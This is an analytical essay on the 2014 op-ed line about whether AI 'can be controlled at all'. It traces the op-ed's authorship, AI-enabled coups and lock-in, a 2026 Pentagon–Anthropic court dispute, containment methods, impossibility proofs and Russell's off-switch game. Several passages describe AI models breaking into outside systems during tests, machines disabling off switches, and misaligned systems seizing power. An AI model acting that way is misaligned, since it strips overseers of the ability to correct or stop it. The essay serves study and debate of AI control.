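# "Whether it can be controlled at all": the line from the 2014 op-ed by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

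## The 2014 op-ed: its authors, its text and how it was published

In an op-ed of about 500 words on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote, "Whereas the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it ..." The Huffington Post, an American news site, published the op-ed on 19 April 2014 as *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. The Independent, a London newspaper, ran a lightly edited version on 1 May.

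Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, was the only one of the four authors who worked on AI. He had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig. The other three were physicists. Stephen Hawking, by far the most famous of the group, was a Cambridge theorist who studied black holes. Max Tegmark was a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Frank Wilczek, also at MIT, had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for his work on the strong nuclear force.

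They tied the article to a new film, Wally Pfister's *Transcendence*, in which activists who fear superintelligent machines shoot a Berkeley AI professor, played by Johnny Depp. Before he dies, his mind is uploaded to a quantum supercomputer, where it soon surpasses human abilities and threatens to take over the world. Baum (2014), a specialist writing in *Film Review*, used the story to discuss whether, and under what circumstances, people should create artificial minds.

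Superintelligence, which the activists fear, means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word as the title of a book later in 2014. In the op-ed, a form of the word, "superintelligent", appears only in the Huffington Post's headline. The text refers to "machines with superhuman intelligence".

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek also relied on the intelligence explosion, an older conjecture about how superintelligence might arrive quickly. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, proposed it in 1965. Designing machines is a mental task, so a machine that outdid people at every mental task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better successor, the successor could build a better one still, and ability might climb very fast without human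 engineers setting the pace. It might also not climb fast, if each improvement turned out to be much harder to find than the last. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the result "the singularity", a point past which nobody could make reliable predictions.

### The argument

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek opened the op-ed by acknowledging that a Hollywood film made it tempting to treat highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but they warned that doing so could be "our worst mistake ever". As evidence of recent progress, they cited self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They attributed these to heavy investment and maturing theory, and expected much greater advances in the coming decades.

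The authors then turn to the benefits. They argue that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so tools that magnify intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. Creating AI, they write, would be "the biggest event in human history", but it might also be the last unless people learned how to avoid the risks. "AI" in that sentence plainly means a machine that nobody had yet built, but the authors also used the term for the programs of 2014, such as Siri. The "it" in the line therefore has to cover both.

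The authors then discussed the risks, starting with the nearest. In the near term, armed forces were considering weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, and the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had called for a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation" to the economy, a point they took from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In the longer term, they saw no fixed limit to what AI could do, because no law of physics prevents particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain. This argument answers the objection that such machines could never exist, but doesn't address when or how anyone might build one.

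The authors next described Good's intelligence explosion, again as something possible, which might "play out differently" from the film. They wrote that one can imagine such technology outsmarting financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers, manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people could not even understand. The line about control comes next, and it reduces the three horizons to two, since autonomous weapons and economic upheaval both fall on its short-term side. It is also conditional. The authors did not assert that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and they did not explain why control might be difficult.

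The last paragraph is about complacency. The authors imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, they wrote, but they thought its response to AI amounted to about that. They complained that little serious research was under way outside a few small non-profit institutes, and named four.

### Drafting and publication

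Tegmark described the op-ed's origins in the first chapter of *Life 3.0* (2017). In the spring of 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, with his wife Meia, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to the Tegmarks' house on 15 March for its first meeting. They agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that the institute's first major goal should be to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark asked Hawking, a fellow physicist, and Russell, whom he had never met, to be co-authors, and both agreed. He and Russell first met in a Paris café that June, after both versions had been published.

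After many edits, *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers rejected the piece, and Tegmark posted it through his own blog account at the Huffington Post. Arianna Huffington wrote back that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the site's front page. According to Tegmark, this prominence led the press to write about AI safety, and interest continued until the end of 2014, with Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who joined the discussion. It is hard to say how much of the coverage the op-ed caused, because Tegmark was describing an early success of his own campaign and he gives Bostrom's book part of the credit for the public debate.

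In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell remembers the article as a review of *Transcendence*. He was at a conference in Iceland when National Public Radio called to ask for an interview about the film, which had just opened in the United States. He had not seen it, because he was living in Paris, where it would not open until June, so he watched it in a Boston cinema on the way home. But the op-ed came out on the film's opening weekend, after the edits and rejections that Tegmark describes, so Russell can hardly have seen the film before the text was nearly finished. The plan for an article came first, and the film gave it a topical opening.

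Russell dates the publication to 19 April, five weeks after the meeting at Tegmark's house. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the same date in its reference list, and copies on personal blogs from 22 April are consistent with it. The reference list also shows that the Huffington Post listed the authors as Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek, and that the article's web address contained Hawking's name, although Tegmark recalls using his own account.

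In The Independent, the order of names became Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek. This order is alphabetical, so Hawking's first place does not indicate that he wrote more of the piece. The headline, however, began with "Stephen Hawking" and a colon, which attributed the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" to him alone. The line below it mentioned the other three only as part of "a group of leading scientists".

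The changes to the text are small. The film is now "playing in cinemas" instead of opening this weekend, the aliens send a message instead of a text message, and the spelling is British. The institutes are no longer called "small", and the Cambridge one now has its correct name, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The closing appeal had addressed everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", but that phrase is gone. Readers of LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, noticed at once that they had seen the article before, and the post *Hawking on AI* describes it as almost the same text.

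The line has the same wording and punctuation in both versions, but its position differs. In the Huffington Post, it ends a long paragraph that starts with the physics of computation. The Independent split that paragraph in two, so there the line ends a two-sentence paragraph, directly after the list of things a superintelligent machine might do.

### Whose words

Parts of the op-ed are older than the meeting in March. In 2013 Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers a yearly question, asked what people should be worried about. Tegmark's answer, *Life As We Know It*, contains much of the later article. The sentence about particles and physical law is there almost word for word, and Good and Vinge are mentioned soon after. Tegmark also called people "curiously complacent", which anticipates the Huffington Post's title, and wrote that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen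 to "life as we know ...", which became humanity in the 2014 op-ed.

The op-ed is more cautious than Tegmark's 2013 piece for Edge. Tegmark had written that if superhuman machines came, the effects "will be explosive", while the op-ed says that an explosive transition "is possible". He had also written that the machines could "rapidly" design better ones, where the op-ed has "repeatedly". The op-ed leaves out his view that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a lifetime, it would be reasonable to spend at least 1% of GDP on studying the matter.

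The closest wording to the line in the earlier text is Tegmark's phrase "Whoever or whatever controls this technology". He wrote that the controller would rapidly become the richest and most powerful in the world, outsmarting the markets, out-inventing and out-patenting the researchers, and out-manipulating the leaders. He used the phrase and the list again in an article of January 2014. The op-ed's list drops the patents and adds incomprehensible weapons, and its subject is the technology itself. Control comes up only in the next sentence, which is the line. "Whoever or whatever" had grouped human owners and self-directing machines together as possible holders of the same power, whereas the line separates the two cases and puts them in order of time.

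Tegmark therefore probably wrote the first draft of the paragraph, but not necessarily its last sentence. The Edge answer doesn't contrast the short term with the long term, and the text went through many rounds of editing between that answer and publication. The theme doesn't show who wrote the line either, since control was Russell's subject as much as Tegmark's. Russell subtitled *Human Compatible* *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. No editor at The Independent wrote the line, because it had already appeared in the Huffington Post. When Tegmark and Russell describe how the op-ed came about, neither says who wrote the line, and no statement about this by Hawking or Wilczek has come to light.

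For another famous sentence there is an answer. Russell writes that the one about the biggest event in human history came from a talk he gave in November 2013 at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in south London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people. It was the first time he had tried out these ideas in public. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future:

- everyone dies, in a pandemic or an asteroid strike for example;
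- everyone lives forever;
- people invent faster-than-light travel;
- a superior alien civilisation visits;
- people invent superintelligent AI.

He picked superintelligent AI, because it could help prevent the catastrophes and bring about eternal life and fast travel, if those were possible. He told the audience that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last". The op-ed's version is softer because it adds "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

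The op-ed's alien comparison also comes from Russell's Dulwich talk. He asked his listeners to imagine humanity learning that aliens would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and contrasted the pandemonium that would follow with the feeble response to AI. In a later talk he turned the comparison into an exchange of emails, in which humanity sends an out-of-office reply.

The evidence for the Dulwich talk is Russell's own recollection, published six years afterwards, but it is consistent with his reuse of the phrase as the title of his first BBC Reith Lecture in 2021, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021) records. Even then, publicity for the lecture credited the sentence to Hawking. The passages with a known history therefore come from Tegmark and Russell, not from Hawking, whom the headline named.

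### First readers

Hawking's name drew attention to *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*. A blogger who copied it out on 22 April remarked that Hawking did not often co-author opinion pieces, least of all one related to a blockbuster.

On LessWrong, Russell's signature counted most. One reader, who had dealt with him as a student and thought him not prone to pet theories, was startled to see his name on the op-ed. The same reader gave little weight to the other three, physicists writing well outside their field. Another reader saw nothing new in the article but called it the biggest endorsement the cause had received so far. That reader wished that Norvig had signed it too and that it had appeared somewhere more respectable than the Huffington Post.

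Several readers there found the reasoning thin. One wrote that the piece would not have persuaded anyone who was not already concerned. Another replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and asked what more anyone could expect from six paragraphs for the general public. The criticism is fair when applied to the line about control. The authors gave a reason from physics for thinking superhuman machines are possible, and used a mechanism from Good to explain how they could arrive suddenly. They supported their doubt that people could control such machines only with a list of alarming abilities and their own standing.

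That standing was somewhat less independent than it looked. The op-ed named four institutes as exceptions to the general neglect, and Tegmark had just co-founded one of them, the Future of Life Institute, which had first met five weeks earlier. A LessWrong reader pointed out that all four authors sat on its scientific advisory board. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were also on the advisory board of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as Moss (2014) noted on the website of Cambridge's philosophers on 6 May. The Centre openly introduced the three as its advisers in its own notice, *Complacency in the face of AI risk*.

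The biographies under the HuffPost text and in The Independent list professorships, prizes and books, but mention no institute. Newspaper readers therefore did not learn from them that the people calling for more research had a stake in the organisations that would do it, though this has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

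## "Who controls it": the claim about the short term

In the first half of the line, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek treat AI as a tool. A tool has no aims of its own, so its effects follow from the aims of whoever controls it. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) gives two examples, both using software that recognises patterns in images. One program predicts the risk of breast cancer from mammograms more accurately than radiologists do. In China, facial recognition helps the authorities watch the Uighur minority.

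Autonomous weapons, the op-ed's near-term example, partly fit the claim that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it. An army decides whether to buy them, where to send them and what counts as a target, and a treaty against them would bind governments. But whoever launches a weapon that picks its own targets gives up the final decision, so the result also depends on whether the weapon does what its owner intended. Clarke and Whittlestone mention border patrol systems that accidentally start firing on one another. Whether AI can be controlled is therefore already a short-term question, as several AI companies found in 2026 when models broke into outside computer systems during tests.

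The op-ed's economic example fits the claim less well. Ownership clearly matters. Clarke and Whittlestone describe a feedback loop in which a firm with more data, computing power and skilled staff builds better products, wins more of the market, and can then afford more of all three. But inequality can also grow without anyone intending it. If thousands of firms each replace some of their staff to keep up with competitors, wages can fall. "Who controls it" therefore has to include the owners of AI systems and the governments that tax and regulate them, as well as the person giving a system its orders.

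The op-ed discusses the economy under a separate medium term, which the line leaves out. The economy fits awkwardly under the line's short term, because the distribution of wealth remains a problem as machines become more capable. If machines did nearly all paid work, most income would go to their owners, and who owned them would matter more than before.

### What the contrast can mean

Read literally, the line implies that who holds AI matters only until its effects depend on whether anyone can control it. A simple case shows that this can't be right. Suppose a system can run a country's armed forces and most of its economy. Its holder either wants the whole population to share the gains or wants to rule for life, and people either can or cannot control the system.

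| | The holder wants to share the gains | The holder wants to rule for life |
|---|---|---|
| **People can control the system** | The population grows richer, and people can correct mistakes | The ruler has an army and a workforce that never refuse an order |
| **Nobody can control the system** | The system's own goals decide the outcome | The system's own goals decide the outcome |

The bottom two cells are the same because if nobody can control the system, good intentions don't help, and a would-be dictator loses power along with everyone else. In the top row, where the system can be controlled, the outcome depends entirely on the aims of whoever holds it, even in the distant future. The question of who holds the system therefore arises only once it can be controlled, and achieving control doesn't answer it.

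The choice of who controls the system matters more when control is more likely to succeed, which is the reverse of what the literal reading suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared gains are worth 100, the dictatorship 10 and the uncontrolled system 0, and that control succeeds with probability *p*. The expected value is then 100*p* with the good holder and 10*p* with the bad one, a difference of 90*p*. Choosing the better holder is therefore worth 9 points if control has a one in ten chance of success, and 81 if the chance is nine in ten.

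The value of control depends on the holder too. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 40 points under the good holder and only 4 under the bad one. Anyone who thinks a permanent tyranny is worse than an uncontrolled system would give the tyranny a negative number, and better control would then worsen the expected outcome under the bad holder. Clarke and Whittlestone similarly write that greater human control over the future is not necessarily desirable, because its value depends on whose values win and how well those values represent everyone else's interests.

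The table simplifies. Control comes in degrees, and the columns affect the rows because a careless or hurried holder is more likely to lose control.

A more charitable reading avoids the mistake, because "depends on" need not mean "depends only on". The words "at all" also suggest that the authors were asking the more basic question, since if nobody can control a machine, the question of who controls it has no answer. The word "whereas" counts against this reading because it contrasts the two halves of the line, and so does the list of abilities just before it, which mentions no human owner. Still, the charitable reading is probably closer to what the authors meant, because a year earlier Tegmark had written of "whoever or whatever" controls the technology. People who see only the quoted line don't have that context.

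### How one group could keep control

There is a separate literature on the top right cell of the table. Clarke and Whittlestone call an impact long-term if people would still feel it in the far future, say a hundred years on. One such impact is "lock-in", in which some important feature of the world, such as a totalitarian regime, becomes fixed for an extremely long time. They explain separately how a group might gain enough power to cause lock-in and how it might keep that power.

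One group could gain power suddenly by building far more capable AI than anyone else and using the lead to dominate the world. Clarke and Whittlestone compare this to the Spanish conquests in the Americas, which were partly due to better technology. Power could also become concentrated gradually. As machines took over more work, people would find it harder to trade labour for income, until workers' share of national income approached zero and the owners of AI systems controlled the future by default.

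To keep its power, a regime could use AI to watch the population, identify opponents and suppress them. It could also build its own values into the AI systems that run society. Past rulers died, and their officials sometimes changed their minds, but Clarke and Whittlestone point out that people can program an AI system to pursue the same goals reliably over a long period. A regime could lock in its values this way only if it could control the AI. Their paper surveys possible effects without estimating how likely they are, and describes subjugation of the world by a small group as a particularly extreme scenario.

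Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, concentrate on how a small group might take power in the first place. Their starting point, in the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, is that even dictators rely on other people today. Armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, and these people can refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack could remove that check in several ways:

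- The head of a government or company could replace staff with an AI workforce loyal to that one person.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then put to use without knowing about it.
- A few senior officials could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to build up power until a coup was possible.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to attempt such a coup, and warns that it could happen in established democracies. Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also argue that governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Most of these measures spread control among more people.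 The audits might also uncover goals that nobody intended, which would help with the long-term question of whether AI can be controlled at all.

A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* observes that if machines took over a country and then handed power to the person who had ordered it, this would be evidence that alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people want) was working. But the commenter also thinks that a coup attempt would make it much easier for misaligned machines to seize power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily bring in other people to keep it in check. If that is right, a holder with bad aims also raises the chance of ending up in the bottom row.

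### Objections to the division

Lock-in makes it hard to divide concerns about AI into near-term and long-term, a division several researchers had already criticized. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (2019) that the debate had split into two camps along these lines, and that the split hid the connections between their problems. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that people who call an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves very advanced AI, that its effects lie far in the future, that it is uncertain, or that it is extreme. These properties don't always go together. For example, a regime could entrench itself with existing surveillance software, and the effects could last for a century.

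Work on autonomous weapons, the op-ed's nearest risk, may also help with its most distant one. Clarke and Whittlestone find it hard to tell a plausible story in which such weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, but they think successful rules for them would be valuable practice for governing advanced AI.

The best defence of the division is practical. A weapons treaty needs diplomats, whereas a method for controlling machines more capable than people needs technical research that may take decades. In 2014 very few people were doing that research, so there was good reason to single it out. This justifies separating the two kinds of work, but the line also ties each kind to a period, and Prunkl and Whittlestone's criticism undermines that link.

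Other critics worry less about dates than about who benefits when people discuss uncontrollable machines. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. According to the research institute DAIR's summary of the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations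 deploying automated systems".

The institute's funding added to the complaint. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

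The wording of the line is open to this criticism. "Whether it can be controlled at all" mentions no people, and a reader could easily forget that companies decide to build such machines and profit from them. But someone can worry about control and still hold companies responsible. The letter reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) asks whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and the next sentence says that "unelected tech leaders" should not make that decision. The letter then addresses its demand to AI laboratories.

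*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, which worried them more to begin with. This is good evidence that one worry does not crowd out the other in public opinion, but the experiments did not measure effects on legislators' time or research money, which are more limited than the public's capacity for worry.

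### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who controls an AI system went to court. Anthropic, an American AI company, had supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon on terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the court's opinion, recounts that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts.

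Hegseth had made two designations under different laws, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set one aside, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk.

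The appeals ruling depended on how much control a developer keeps over a model after delivering it. Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. It held that, under the 2018 law, a supplier that can "manipulate" a product to deny its function is a risk whatever its motives. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation.

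The Pentagon's supporters worry about a supplier that can overrule its customer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, criticised Lin's decision for giving too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for military operations. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer responded at the appeals hearing that the government doesn't have to buy the model if it doesn't meet its needs. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law concerned deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

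Henderson's warning matters for the concentration of power because, if every supplier must accept all lawful uses, buying from several of them, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend, gives less protection against a government that misuses AI. But an unelected company that decides what an army may do with its main software also holds considerable power. In this case the Pentagon chose the tasks, while Anthropic trained the model and set limits on its use, so there was no single controller of the kind the line's "who" suggests.

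The dispute was about both who controls AI and whether it will do what its user expects. Anthropic defended its limits partly by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained" models might shut down in the middle of an operation.

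On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

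## "Whether it can be controlled at all": the claim about the long term

The second half of the line leaves open whether people can control advanced AI. Because it says "at all", even partial control of very capable machines, with accidents along the way, would count as control. Much of the later argument that control is impossible concerns complete control, which is a stricter standard.

Researchers use the term "control problem" for the difficulty of keeping an AI system more capable than its makers within limits that people set and can change. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the problem. Many of them describe alignment, which concerns what a system aims at, rather than control, which is people's ability to stop or correct it.

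A system can be controllable but have the wrong goal, or have the right goal but be impossible to control. A warehouse robot that stacks boxes against the fire exit has the wrong goal, but a worker can unplug it. A machine might also run a country's power grid just as its citizens want and block every attempt to change how it does so. The citizens would have no reason to object until they changed their minds or found that the machine had slightly misunderstood them, and by then they could not correct it. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made the same distinction in November 2026. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

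Official definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, it is enough that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition requires a catastrophe. Yampolskiy likewise writes that losing control need not threaten humanity's existence and means only that people are no longer in charge.

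### From Turing to Bostrom

The worry is much older than the op-ed. In a 1951 radio talk, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Alan Turing said that people might keep machines that think subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that humanity should feel greatly humbled even so. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was less sure that anyone could intervene. He warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

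I. J. Good, proposing the intelligence explosion in 1965, wrote that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. The condition is slightly circular, because the machine has to be docile before anyone can trust its advice on keeping it docile.

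Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published a few months after the op-ed, divided possible solutions into limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, summarise his list. To limit a system's abilities, its makers could:

- confine it physically or cut its connections to the outside;
- make it depend on rewards that people control;
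- run it on poor hardware or give it poor data;
- install triggers that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous.

An AI's makers could shape its goals by writing ethical rules into it, training it to stay within narrow constraints, or giving it a procedure for finding better moral rules than they know. They could also start with something already benign, such as a human brain, and extend its abilities.

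Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these. A machine sealed in a metal cage with no way to communicate may be safe, but it is useless, and any channel that makes it useful also lets it influence people. A machine told to maximise happiness might decide computer simulations of happy thoughts are more efficient than living people. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that limits on ability are at best temporary. Even an off switch, apparently the simplest limit, depends partly on the machine's goals, since a capable machine with a reason to keep running might disable it.

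### Arguments that control is impossible

Alfonseca and his co-authors offer a mathematical argument, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. They build on the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can examine every other program, together with its input, and always determine correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Alfonseca and his co-authors imagine a similar checker, Harm, which would determine whether running a given program would harm people. A perfect guard could consult Harm and block every dangerous program. They prove that Harm cannot exist:

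1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and afterwards does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Give the new program to Harm. A correct answer about harm is also a correct answer about whether *T* stops.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved that no program can do.

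To extend the result to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it could harm people.

The proof is valid, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. It rules out a checker that judges every possible program correctly, whereas engineers need only one useful program that they can show to be safe. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving, for example, that a program written to count down from ten and then stop will do so. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless, which would block every harmful program along with many harmless ones.

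Alfonseca and his co-authors illustrate the difficulty with the "busy beaver", which has since become a good example of this reply too. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all very simple programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best program known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about forty others remained that nobody had proved would run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and produced a computer-checked proof that the best program known was indeed the best. The general problem is still unsolvable, but the contributors only needed to settle the programs of one size.

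Alfonseca and his co-authors anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can prove some software correct, in train scheduling for example, but only by restricting the programs and their inputs. They argue that a machine meant to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not accept such restrictions. This may well be true, and it is the more worrying part of their case, but it is an engineering judgement that doesn't follow from the theorem. A proof of safety would also need a precise definition of harm, which nobody has. The paper's conclusion is more modest than its title. Alfonseca and his co-authors write that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and that computability theory cannot determine whether superintelligence would be similarly safe in practice.

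Yampolskiy's case is broader. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown this for the control problem. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and illustrates the possible kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

| Kind of control | What the car does |
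|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Pulls over at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no order and stops at a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good |

Further down the table, the car makes fewer stupid mistakes and the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both control and safety, because people who keep control can still give contradictory or malicious orders.

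Malicious orders are a real danger, but they come from whoever holds the machine, and they do harm only if it obeys. For the rest of the dilemma, the car that pulls over at the first safe place seems a tolerable compromise. It does what the passenger asked without causing a crash, and the passenger can still give it another order. Yampolskiy would reply that any compromise leaves some risk, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. That is a strong reason not to build such a machine, but people could have a great deal of control over a machine that it would still be unwise to build.

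He also quotes an older objection to his own position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued that anyone who calls safe superintelligence theoretically impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time, and said he would feel relaxed about humanity's chances if it had 200 years and no penalty for failure. The word "can" in the line covers both whether control is possible in principle and whether people will achieve it before they need it, and the impossibility proofs apply only to the first question.

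The word "it" is ambiguous too, because it could refer to a single machine or to AI as a technology. Yampolskiy reproduces a short argument that nobody can solve the control problem for all AI at once. Even if someone built a provably safe program, someone else could copy it, remove the safeguards and distribute the result too widely to recall. This argument matters only if "it" means AI as a technology. In that case, a safe design is not enough, and control also requires rules about what people may build and release.

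### Russell's answer: a machine unsure of what people want

Russell worked on a technical answer in the years after the op-ed. In *Human Compatible* he calls the off-switch problem "really the core of the problem of control". He argues that even without a survival instinct, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off.

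Russell, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, proposed that a machine should aim to do what is best for a person while remaining unsure what that is. In their off-switch game, one machine is considering an action whose value to one person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. The machine can act without asking, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

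E is the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On its own, the machine must either act or switch itself off, so it can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, and the person allows the action exactly when it is good, it gets E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never lower, because the person blocks the action only when it is bad. It is strictly higher whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

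Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to the person is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so a machine whose goal is the person's benefit does not disable the switch.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.4 × 10 × *q*, which comes to 6 − 10*q*. That is more than 2 only while *q* is below 0.4. The margin shrinks as the machine grows more confident:

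| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Defers only if the person's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

If the stakes are equal on both sides, the machine defers to the person only while the person is less likely than the machine to be wrong. This is worrying for superintelligence, because a machine that keeps learning about people would grow more confident while their rate of mistakes stayed about the same.

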